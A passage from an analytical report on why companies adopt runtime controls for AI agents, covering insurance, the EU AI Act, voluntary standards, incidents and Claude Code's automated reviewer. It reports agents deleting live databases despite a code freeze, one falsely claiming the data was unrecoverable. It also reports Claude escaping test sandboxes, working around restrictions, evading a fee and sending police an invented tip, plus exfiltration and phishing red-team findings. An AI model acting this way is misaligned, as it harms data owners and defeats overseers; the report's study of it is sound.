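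Makers can reduce the work of certification for their customers. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, estimates that agents built on its platform may already satisfy up to 75% of the requirements, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. That figure is a maximum, and the company is promoting its own product. If insurance becomes important to customers, a maker could gain business by including controls as standard, even though the customer bears most of the risk.

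AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. A lenient test would bring in more customers, but AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused expensive accidents, which gives it a reason to be strict. That reason is strong only if AIUC itself bears a large share of the claims, and even then, serious losses could take years to appear.

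Cyber insurance is the natural precedent. Fenwick explains that insurers first faced "silent cyber" risk, meaning cyber losses under traditional policies that were not written with them in mind. Insurers then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. AI insurance seems to be following a similar path, but it is unsettled whether buying cyber insurance made companies more secure.

Comparing similar companies before and after an insurer required a particular control would better show whether insurance makes companies safer than comparing insured companies with uninsured ones. AIUC could eventually do this for agents if it recorded which controls were working when each loss occurred. The simpler comparison would not answer the question because insurers may turn away the least secure applicants, so insured companies could look safer even if the insurance changed nothing. Insured companies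 might also become less careful because someone else will pay for their losses.

### Do controls follow the losses?

Makers' choices fit this view fairly well. They accept little liability to business customers, and they more often leave guardrails to those customers than to consumers. But businesses differ in the limits they need, so makers might leave guardrails to them even if makers had to pay for the damage. Perplexity's Comet had weak defaults at the end of 2025 even though it is a consumer product.

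This view explains deployers' behaviour less well. They bear most of the losses, yet only about a third of EMA's respondents checked an agent's authority when it tried to act. Wu and colleagues found that developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reviewed most kinds of action less closely than other developers did. If the prospect of paying for damage drove their behaviour, we would expect them to review actions more closely.

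One explanation is that the company pays for the damage while an employee decides whether to read the prompt. A programmer who skips a check may finish the project on time, and the company's lawyers may never hear about it. Larger potential losses would change this only if managers acted on them, for instance by locking settings or rewarding careful reviews. Deployers may also underestimate the risk or may not have suffered a serious loss yet.

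Audit logs are scarce in Wei's mostly open-source projects, but this is weak evidence for or against this view, because many of the developers probably had little reason to fear being sued.

The EU directive offers a better test because it increases makers' liability to individuals but leaves their liability for most business losses unchanged. If liability matters, makers should strengthen the defaults in consumer agents sold in Europe before those in business agents. Makers that use the same software for both might improve them together, which would make the effect harder to see. If makers changed only their terms of service, that would suggest they were still trying to shift losses to others instead of preventing them.

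## The view that law, standards and buyers' requirements decide adoption

Liability makes a company pay after an accident, while a law or a large customer can require a control before anyone uses the agent. On this view, makers build the controls outsiders demand, deployers turn on the ones outsiders check, and both neglect the rest.

Suppose a start-up sells a hiring agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and sends rejection emails. It can face outside requirements from laws, technical standards and buyers. A law may require it to keep logs. Under the EU AI Act, a company that ignores its duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A technical standard can specify what a good log contains, which saves the start-up's engineers design work and gives an auditor something to check. A bank that wants to buy the agent may send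 a questionnaire asking how long the start-up keeps its logs and who can stop the agent, and the start-up could lose the sale if it gives a bad answer.

The questionnaire may be the most powerful of the three. In the flood example, a maker with capped liability would save only $3,000 a year by adding a control that cost $40,000. If a bank would pay $100,000 a year for the agent, but only with the control, the maker has a good reason to build it. It can then supply the control to all its other customers for little more, even if they didn't ask for it. Governments are also large buyers, and American federal agencies generally need a cloud service to have a security authorisation called FedRAMP before they can use it.

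If this view is right, controls should appear first where auditors ask for them. Logs, access rights and stop controls should spread faster than sandboxes, and business products should get controls before consumer products. Agents for hiring, lending and healthcare, which regulators watch closely, should have more controls than agents for programming. Makers should hurry to add controls before a legal deadline and slow down if regulators postpone it.

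### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications. The table lists the duties that correspond to runtime controls, as they appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the European Commission's *Article 14*, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

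| Control | The maker must | The deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Monitor the system in use |
| Log retention | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
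| Stopping | Let overseers halt the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar | Suspend use if the system may present a risk, and inform the maker and the authorities |

The Act leaves the contents of the log fairly open. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify a log for an agent's session. The hiring start-up might therefore record each candidate's rank but not the hidden sentence in a CV that pushed one candidate to the top.

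Two papers argue that such a thin log would not comply. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the law will require anyone running a high-risk agent to be able to reconstruct who authorised what. That is hard when several agents, perhaps at different companies, keep separate logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full list of tool calls and errors is insufficient, because many failures happen when it is unclear which people or software were supposed to check what. Both arguments are plausible, since the Act requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. But a maker that wants a cheap log will interpret the requirement more narrowly until a standard or a court rules that interpretation out.

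The six-month retention period is shorter than the minimum of one year that AWS recommends for compliance logs, though much longer than the two weeks it suggests for debug logs.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override it and stop it, but not that they approve every action. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article requires something like an approval prompt only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The hiring start-up could perhaps let its agent send rejections without approval and give a recruiter a dashboard and a stop button. It is uncertain whether this would be enough, because oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

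### Which agents have to comply, and when

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, education and essential services, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

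The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The law depended on the standards because the Act describes the results required but not how engineers should achieve them.

Some products will stay exempt even after the new dates. If a maker puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling more units of the same system without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring agent launched on 1 December 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply from the start to one launched two days later. This rewards makers for launching early and leaving the design alone. Most agents change too often to benefit for long, although it isn't clear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change.

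Many agents fall outside the high-risk rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the classification depends on what an agent is for, not on how it works. The retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside the rules however much money it could move, and so would most coding agents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts military systems, systems built only for scientific research, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Act also exempts open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules.

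General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same assistant can book a flight or sort job applications. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines count such systems as high-risk unless the maker explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A maker could therefore avoid the duties for high-risk systems by rewriting its documents instead of adding controls. This seems likely, because makers already use their terms to pass losses to customers.

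*Boiling the Frog* (2026) concludes that when an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, the company that supplies the agent has the maker's legal duties. But if that company has properly excluded hiring from the agent's permitted uses, the employer can become the legal "provider" under another article of the Act. The employer would then be responsible for the logs and stop button of software it did not write. Few employers are likely to realise this when an employee uses an agent in this way.

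William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, explains that the Commission treats agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose as one system. The start-up therefore could not avoid the rules by having one agent read the applications, another rank them and a third send the emails.

### Voluntary frameworks and technical standards

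Outside the EU, regulators have mostly relied on voluntary texts. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework with banks and financial technology companies, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The framework covers what an agent may do, how software should assess a proposed action before carrying it out, and what records to keep. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* adds that it also addresses when a person should step in.

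SAFR is closer to the workings of an agent than the AI Act is, because it covers the moment between the model proposing an action and the action being carried out. But Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. A bank can ignore it without breaking a rule, but might find it awkward to explain to MAS why it had rejected a framework that MAS helped to publish.

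Singapore had already issued broader guidance in January. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it recommends technical and other measures while keeping people accountable for what agents do.

American bank regulators have asked for less. Their April 2026 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models excludes agentic AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that this omission makes it harder for regulators and banks to discuss agents in common terms. It finds that no published standard explains how to state, in a form others can test, what a deployed agent may do and under what containment. Hsu used to head the agency that supervises America's national banks, so he knows what examiners ask for. He and two of his co-authors work with MLCommons,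 a benchmarking organisation that would help to fill the gap.

Other bodies have published work that a buyer could turn into a questionnaire. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a profile that extends NIST's voluntary risk framework to agents. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, includes rules on authorisation.

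| Text | Who has to follow it | Controls it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Logs, human oversight, stop controls |
| SAFR | Nobody | Permission rules, checks before an action, human oversight, records |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Nobody | Identity, authorisation, logging |
| Berkeley's agentic profile | Nobody | Human oversight, monitoring, shutdown |
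| OWASP's list of agent risks | Nobody | Limits on tools and access, human approval |
| MCP's authorisation rules | Developers who choose to support them | Access to outside tools |

A voluntary standard can become compulsory for a company if a customer writes it into their contract. This is the best argument for taking these standards seriously, but its strength depends on how many customers do this, which is hard to know because contracts are rarely public.

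MCP shows that a standard can spread quickly without any law. By the end of 2025, about 13 months after Anthropic released it, 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index supported it. But makers adopted MCP because it lets their agents use more tools. Authorisation was optional in the protocol's 2025 versions, so a product could support MCP without checking who may use a tool. Even when a developer follows the authorisation rules, those rules only control access, so an agent with permission to issue refunds could still issue too many.

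### Do controls appear where auditors ask for them?

The AI Agent Index suggests that buyers influence makers. Staufer and colleagues found that only five of the 30 products document no compliance standard. Common standards include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects information, and FedRAMP. By contrast, ten products have no documented AI safety framework, which is a published policy on the risks of the company's AI, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This difference is roughly what the view predicts, because corporate buyers have asked about information security for years, whereas safety frameworks are newer.

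The contrast between standards and safety frameworks is sharper if we exclude Chinese companies. Four of the five products without a documented standard come from companies incorporated in China. Among the 25 products from companies incorporated elsewhere, only one lacks a documented standard, but six lack a safety framework. Companies that want to sell to American and European businesses may have little choice but to get certified. However, Staufer and colleagues note that Chinese companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

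A buyer can learn little from the certificates about how the agent behaves. Twenty-five of the 30 products disclose no results from internal safety tests, and at least 20 of those 25 document a compliance standard. Information about outside testing is missing for 23 products.

HubSpot Breeze, which lets companies build agents by filling in templates, is one example. HubSpot documents compliance with SOC 2 and with European and American privacy laws. It has also hired PacketLabs to try to break into the product, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Customers limit what an agent does by assigning tools and user roles, and they are responsible for agent-specific guardrails.

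A clinic considering HubSpot's Breeze might ask whether HubSpot has a SOC 2 report and complies with American health privacy law. The answer is yes. The clinic might also ask whether an agent that starts when a patient's record changes will wait for approval before acting, which depends on how the clinic sets it up. A standard questionnaire is more likely to include the first question because HubSpot can give every customer the same answer.

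This isn't necessarily negligent, because Breeze agents work mainly with a company's own databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox that limits harm to outsiders. But Breeze had no documented stop control at the end of 2025, and adding one is harder for a clinic than changing a permission.

The view's predictions about particular controls are less accurate. It correctly predicts that documented stop controls are more common than documented sandboxes. But sandboxes and approval prompts are most common in developer tools and browser agents, which the AI Act mostly does not regulate, rather than in the enterprise platforms that companies could use for hiring or lending.

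Few of Wei's projects have audit logs, but this is weak evidence against the view, because most of the projects have no corporate buyer to satisfy and the Act exempts many of them. The EMA survey is stronger evidence against it. Its respondents worked at large organisations, which usually have to deal with auditors, yet almost half lacked an easy audit trail for their agents. Auditors may not have started asking about agents. If so, the prediction is untested at these companies, and audit trails should improve once auditors ask.

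### Do makers release controls to meet legal deadlines?

At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products in the Index had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. That was seven months before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply and 23 months before their current start date. Some makers may have been preparing early, but most of these products are general-purpose assistants or business tools that might never count as high-risk. A stop button also helps users who give the wrong instruction, so makers had a reason to add one without a law.

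Makers have kept releasing controls as the AI Act deadline has been pushed back. Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification in June 2026, and Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code in August, within weeks of the postponement. Both companies must have started work earlier, so the dates alone don't show that they ignored the law. But the AI Act does not require an automated reviewer, and Anthropic said it made the change because people were approving nearly everything.

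A better test is possible because one part of the Act, its transparency rules, took effect on time. Since 2 August 2026, these rules have required makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The duty to mark synthetic content also began in August, with extra time until 2 December for products already on sale. At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 products in the Index had no documented default for telling people they were dealing with AI, and enterprise platforms generally left this disclosure to their customers. Only three products could add a hidden mark to images or other media they generated.

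If researchers repeat the Index and find that most products now disclose that they are AI, while stop controls and sandboxes go undocumented as often as before, the law would be a likely cause of the change. If disclosure has barely changed, there would be little reason to expect much from the logging rules in 2027. Disclosure takes much less work to add than a good audit log, so even a clear rise in disclosure would not guarantee that makers will comply with the more demanding duties.

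### Do certificates reward paperwork?

Critics of compliance argue that companies will do whatever satisfies the auditor at the lowest cost. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company that could send every action to a human reviewer, which would meet the letter of the AI Act's oversight rule but defeat its purpose. A recruiter who has to approve 500 rejections in an afternoon will not read 500 applications, so the company would have a complete record of approvals that involved almost no human judgement.

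*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends that they instead record the reviewer's name, what the reviewer has authority to decide, what should make them intervene, whom they should contact and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

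The usual reply is that paperwork has practical effects. A security team that has asked for a logging system for two years may get the money when a customer's auditor asks for one. A person assigned to oversee the hiring agent has a reason to complain if the stop button doesn't work. Regulators and injured people can compare an auditor's file with what the company actually did.

This reply is more convincing for logs than for approval prompts. A log kept only to satisfy an auditor can still help someone investigate an accident if it contains the right information. But when someone approves an action without thinking about it, the approval does nothing to prevent an accident, and afterwards it mostly helps the company blame the person who clicked. We should therefore expect outside requirements to produce useful records more often than useful oversight.

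Hsu and colleagues propose a form of assurance that would be harder to satisfy with documents. For each deployed agent, a bank would state how much the agent does on its own, where it works, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. Each statement would have to be testable. For example, a claim that a person approves important actions would fail if the approval log showed people accepting by reflex, and a claim about a control would fail if the control was documented but missing from the running system.

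The first of the three proposed levels of assurance still relies on evidence the bank compiles itself. At the second, the bank tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. An agent that failed a minimum safety requirement would get no assurance at any level, however well it did its job on average.

A platform could pass some of this assurance on to its customers. Hsu and colleagues suggest that companies offering agent-building platforms should guarantee a limit on what any agent built there can do, and enforce it in software. For a product like HubSpot's Breeze, that might mean that no background agent can write to patients without approval, whatever settings the clinic chooses. HubSpot would have to accept that some customers would find the limit too strict.

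The proposal is a working draft, and it would be expensive to follow. A new model, tool or set of credentials could invalidate a bank's earlier test results and require at least some retesting, so banks whose agents change every few weeks would need a permanent testing budget. Many would probably stop at the first level unless a regulator or a large customer insisted on the higher ones.

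## The view that incidents force adoption

The fifth explanation is that companies neglect a control until an agent does visible harm, then add it quickly. Buyers and chief executives tend to ask about the most recent failure.

Before an accident, a control competes with features customers are asking for, and it only protects against a loss that may never happen. An accident shows engineers which control was missing and helps them get the money to build it. A company that does nothing after an accident can also lose sales, even if no regulator or insurer gets involved.

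An incident can lead a company to adopt a control even if nobody panics. In the flood example, the $40,000 control is worth buying only if the property company puts the yearly chance of a flood above about 2.8%. Suppose its managers think there is a 90% probability that the chance is 2% and a 10% probability that it is 8%. Their average estimate is 2.6%, so they go without the control. Then the building floods. A flood is four times as likely if the higher figure is right, so the managers should raise that figure's probability from 10% to about 31%. Their average estimate rises to 3.8%, and the control would save them about $55,000 a year. A year without a flood would only have lowered the estimate from 2.60% to 2.57%.

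One accident can therefore change a decision that would otherwise have stood for years. If this view is right, we should see adoption come in jumps, with new controls that address whatever failed. We should also see competitors with the same weakness add those controls, while controls against damage that nobody sees stay rare.

### Five incidents and the responses to them

Someone directly involved in each of the five cases below gave an account of it. Jason Lemkin's company SaaStr, which runs a community for people in business software, described how an agent on the app-building platform Replit deleted its database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wrote about losing a database hosted by the cloud provider Railway. Anthropic reported the other three cases. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers intrusions during tests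 of its models' hacking skills, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers actions on ordinary websites. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* summarises Anthropic's account of a flaw in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people who are less able to judge shell commands.

| Incident | What the agent did | Missing or ineffective control | Who noticed | What the company changed, and when | Is the change a default? |
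|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a code freeze | Test and live data shared one database, and the freeze was only an instruction | The customer | Separate databases, three days after the customer's public complaint | Yes, at first for new apps only |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database and its backups | Railway asked for no confirmation, and the agent's credentials were too broad | The customer | Railway widened its 48-hour delay on deletions, within days of the first press reports | Apparently, as Railway's policy |
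| Anthropic's hacking tests, reported July 2026 | Gained access to real companies' systems | The test environment had an internet connection by mistake, and nothing blocked the agent in real time | Anthropic, when it searched old records | Real-time blocking and stronger sandboxes, within about a month | In high-risk tests, not in products |
| Actions on real websites, reported October 2026 | Exploited a server flaw, avoided a fee for data and sent police an invented tip | The agent worked around restrictions while it had live internet access | Mostly Anthropic, in a wider search | No live internet access in internal evaluations, announced with the report | Yes, in internal evaluations, until new monitoring proves reliable |
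| Claude Cowork | Could upload a user's files to an attacker's account | A network filter checked the destination but not the account | An outsider, who reported the flaw | The filter accepts only the session's own credentials (InfoQ gives no date) | Yes, built in |

In the first three cases, people relied on what they told the model, and no software enforced it. Lemkin's side warned Replit's agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. Crane's agent could afterwards list the safety rules it had broken. In the hacking tests, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access.

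The size of the harm doesn't predict the speed of the response very well, and publicity seems to matter at least as much. Lemkin said the Replit project was a demonstration app, though it held real data, and that he lost about 100 hours of work in the deletion, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit recovered the data from a backup. Some of PocketOS's customers, by contrast, could not run their businesses without its software. Anthropic described the impact of the October cases as minimal but still cut off internet access.

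### Replit had announced its fix two months earlier

Lemkin complained publicly on Friday, 18 July 2025. The agent had deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, then falsely said nobody could restore them. The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said his team had worked over the weekend to start separating test data from live data. On Monday, Replit launched a trial version of separate test and live databases for new apps and promised to move existing apps to the new setup automatically, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), part of an index of company blogs.

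Three days is very fast for a change to how every app stores its data. "Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding", a post that Plushcap dates to 15 May, probably explains the speed (vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI). In what appears to be a summary of the same post, Plushcap lists two features Replit was introducing, among others: separate databases for development and live use, and an operating-system sandbox to keep the agent from accidentally erasing key files. A day later, Replit (2025) released a tool for returning to earlier versions of a project.

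So Replit knew about the danger and had chosen a remedy before Lemkin lost anything. The deletion probably brought the launch forward, but by how much is unclear, because the database separation may have been almost ready. Replit published seven blog posts that month, so product news would have followed almost any event. A post on 29 July is better evidence of a link than the timing, because it presented the database separation and other safety features as ways to prevent losses like Lemkin's.

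Separating the production database fixed a general weakness, because it keeps the agent away from live data by default, whatever mistake the agent makes while building an app. Replit's current documentation describes a separate production database that opens in read-only mode when a user browses it.

Replit moved quickly on the fix it had already designed but did much less about the code freeze, a harder problem. It added a mode in which the agent discusses plans without changing any code, but the default is still "Build mode", according to Replit's announcement, quoted by PulseAugur. Users therefore have to remember to switch modes to keep the agent from editing code. SaaStr concluded that the planning mode would not truly enforce a freeze, and said that other vibe-coding platforms had the same problem.

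### Railway changed its policy after the PocketOS deletion

Nine months later, Crane's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the problem began in staging, a test copy of the system, but the agent's credentials also worked on the live system. A single request erased the data and its backups because Railway kept both on the same storage volume. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model, and he complained that the industry "markets AI safety faster than it ships it".

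Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Railway must already have had a delay that did not cover this kind of deletion, so like Replit, it extended an existing idea.

The two-day delay guards against unwanted deletions by agents better than a confirmation step would, because an agent that can send a deletion request can often send the confirmation too. The delay gives a person time to notice and reverse the deletion, and it protects customers whichever agent they use.

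Tom's Hardware noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement. If they changed nothing, a Cursor user who keeps data with another cloud provider is no safer than before. Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers, so it had a reputation to protect, and it also controlled the deletion command.

This case counts against the idea that competitors learn from each other's accidents. The press had covered Replit's deletion widely, yet in April 2026 an agent could still reach live data on Railway from a staging environment. The lesson may have seemed less relevant to Railway because the two companies are not close competitors and Railway's customers configure more of their setup themselves.

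### How OpenAI's accident changed Anthropic's tests

The best evidence that one company's accident can change another company's controls comes from AI laboratories' tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached real systems.

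Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review and also showed the need to strengthen the sandbox itself. Until then, Anthropic had relied mainly on the test environment being set up correctly. It paused the tests and built an automatic detector that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

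Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to follow new practices too. Their hacking tests should have no internet access by default. Before each test, the organisations should check the sandbox and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. These measures address many possible mistakes, including ones unlike the misconfiguration that caused the July cases.

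However, Anthropic had begun a broad security effort in early April, months before it found the intrusions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and the incidents revealed that gap.

Few of these changes reach ordinary customers. Anthropic says the new practices for testers do not apply to people using models with the usual safeguards. In September, it said the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A retailer choosing an agent platform therefore can't infer much from the July response about the controls it will get. The practices may spread a little further, since Anthropic is preparing similar ones for partners who use Claude Mythos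 5 without cyber safeguards.

Anthropic's October response included a fix for known cases and a fix for a general weakness. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new tooling blocked every case it described. This is encouraging, but engineers already knew about those cases when they tested the tooling, and the next workaround may look different. Turning off live internet access also protects real websites from workarounds nobody has thought of, but it makes realistic testing harder, so Anthropic intends it to be temporary.

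Incidents can also lead to controls through government action. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the October disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. If another company now adds controls, it will be hard to tell whether it did so because of the incident or the directive.

### Controls that arrived without an accident

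Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code without a disaster forcing it to. InfoQ reports that it did so after finding that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, which supports the explanation based on attention.

Companies can also stage their own failures. In an exercise at Anthropic, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to send login credentials outside the company. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts, which gave Anthropic clear evidence that a sandbox must block such transfers even when the request appears to come from an authorised user.

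Warnings from outsiders can have the same effect. The Cowork flaw came to light because someone outside Anthropic reported it. People also reported that Claude Code processed a project's settings before the user had said whether they trusted the folder, and Anthropic changed the order for all users. These examples suggest a weaker version of the incident view, in which a company acts once it has specific evidence that its product can fail, even if no one has suffered a loss. Popular products probably benefit most, because more people look for their flaws.

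The AI Agent Index also shows that many makers had controls before most of these incidents. At the end of 2025, most of its products had a documented stop control, and only one of the dated incidents in the table, Replit's, had happened. Earlier accidents may have persuaded some makers to add controls.

The incident view does better at explaining why audit logs are scarce. When an agent deletes a database, people notice a missing log only if an investigator looks for it, and even then the press will probably write about the deletion. In all five cases, the main changes the companies described were limits on what an agent could reach or do.

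### What public reports leave out

The five incidents are not a representative sample. Lemkin and Crane both run companies and posted about their losses on X. A small retailer that lost about $2,000 to mistaken refunds might complain to the platform's support desk and never mention it in public. Larger companies often have reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting their reputation or complying with a confidential settlement. Near misses are even less likely to be reported, because a user who cancels a run just before it deletes a folder has lost nothing.

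According to Fortune, none of the organisations affected by the incidents Anthropic reported in July had detected the intrusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes another incident, from January 2026, that Anthropic did not discover until August. A company that never searches its records would not have reported any of these incidents, so Anthropic's three entries in the table may partly reflect its willingness to search and publish.

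Even Anthropic's reports don't show how common the problem is. Rijo points out that the October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Most of the affected organisations are anonymous, partly at their own request, so outsiders can't easily check what happened.

These gaps could make the incident view look stronger or weaker than it is. Companies tend to announce fixes after a public failure, so quick responses are easier to find than cases where nothing changed. But a company that adds a control after a private loss may present it as an ordinary improvement, which outsiders would then count as adoption without an incident.

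Public reports also over-represent sudden, dramatic damage. If companies learn mainly from the news, they will protect databases from deletion before they protect payment systems from a slow run of small, plausible refunds, even if the refunds cost more in total.

### Did companies become more cautious in August 2026?

A survey by the technology publication VentureBeat may show that deployers reacted to the summer's incidents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the survey's results for organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said that they already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated test results alone, or were working to allow this within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

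The timing is consistent with this view. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in late July, Anthropic reported its own incidents on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another on 4 August. But Plumb says the data does not establish why respondents became more cautious. The incidents involved models in hacking tests, while the survey asked about releasing changes to a company's own software.

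The August survey had 140 respondents, or about 118 after excluding the 16% whose organisations did not deploy autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and these respondents were self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members. The July survey had a separate group of respondents, so comparing the two can't show whether any particular company changed its mind.

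A larger share of August's respondents had the final say over buying AI, 53% compared with 44% in July. This does not explain the fall by itself, because the figure among those buyers at organisations with agents dropped even further, from 88% to 61%. But the two samples seem to have differed in more than seniority. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys, and so many companies are unlikely to have adopted the same tools in a single month. Whatever difference between the samples caused that rise could also have affected the answers about human approval.

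The headline figure also covers both current practice and plans. In August, 32% of respondents at organisations with agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, and another 24% were working towards it. Some or all of the fall from July could therefore come from companies postponing their plans, which is much easier than restoring human review to a process that runs without it.

Respondents may have been reacting to their own failures instead of the news. Among those whose organisations test AI before releasing it, 61% said that in the past year an agent or another AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a problem for customers. Most of those problems probably never became public. If they made companies more cautious, incidents would indeed be driving adoption, but a table of famous accidents would leave out most of the relevant ones.

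Spending expectations changed much less than opinions about approval. When VentureBeat asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 31% of respondents chose human review in July and 30% in August.

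## Whether an automated reviewer should replace human approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans, replacing prompts that asked users to approve each command. A survey would record this as dropping a control if it counted approval prompts, but as adopting one if it counted automated checks.

Supporters of automated review argue that it avoids the fatigue programmers develop from repeated checking. Critics object that a model's verdicts are hard to predict and that no person has approved the harmful actions it lets through. Since users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is often a user who approves by habit, or bypass mode with no review.

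### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses fixed rules for the easy cases and a model for the rest. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the company's March account of the design describe these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. It sets aside allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, such as a rule that allows all Python commands.
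2. Most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. A few protected files are exceptions.
3. Almost everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewer. A fast filter answers "block" or "allow" in a single word and leans towards blocking.
4. If the filter wants to block, the reviewer considers the action again, this time reasoning at length before it decides.
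5. If the answer is still "block", the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete a batch of branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the branches on their own computer.

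The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This means the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. In the kettle case, the reviewer would never read the warehouse note, so it would probably block the extra refunds. It would also block them if the finance department had used that note to authorise all forty refunds.

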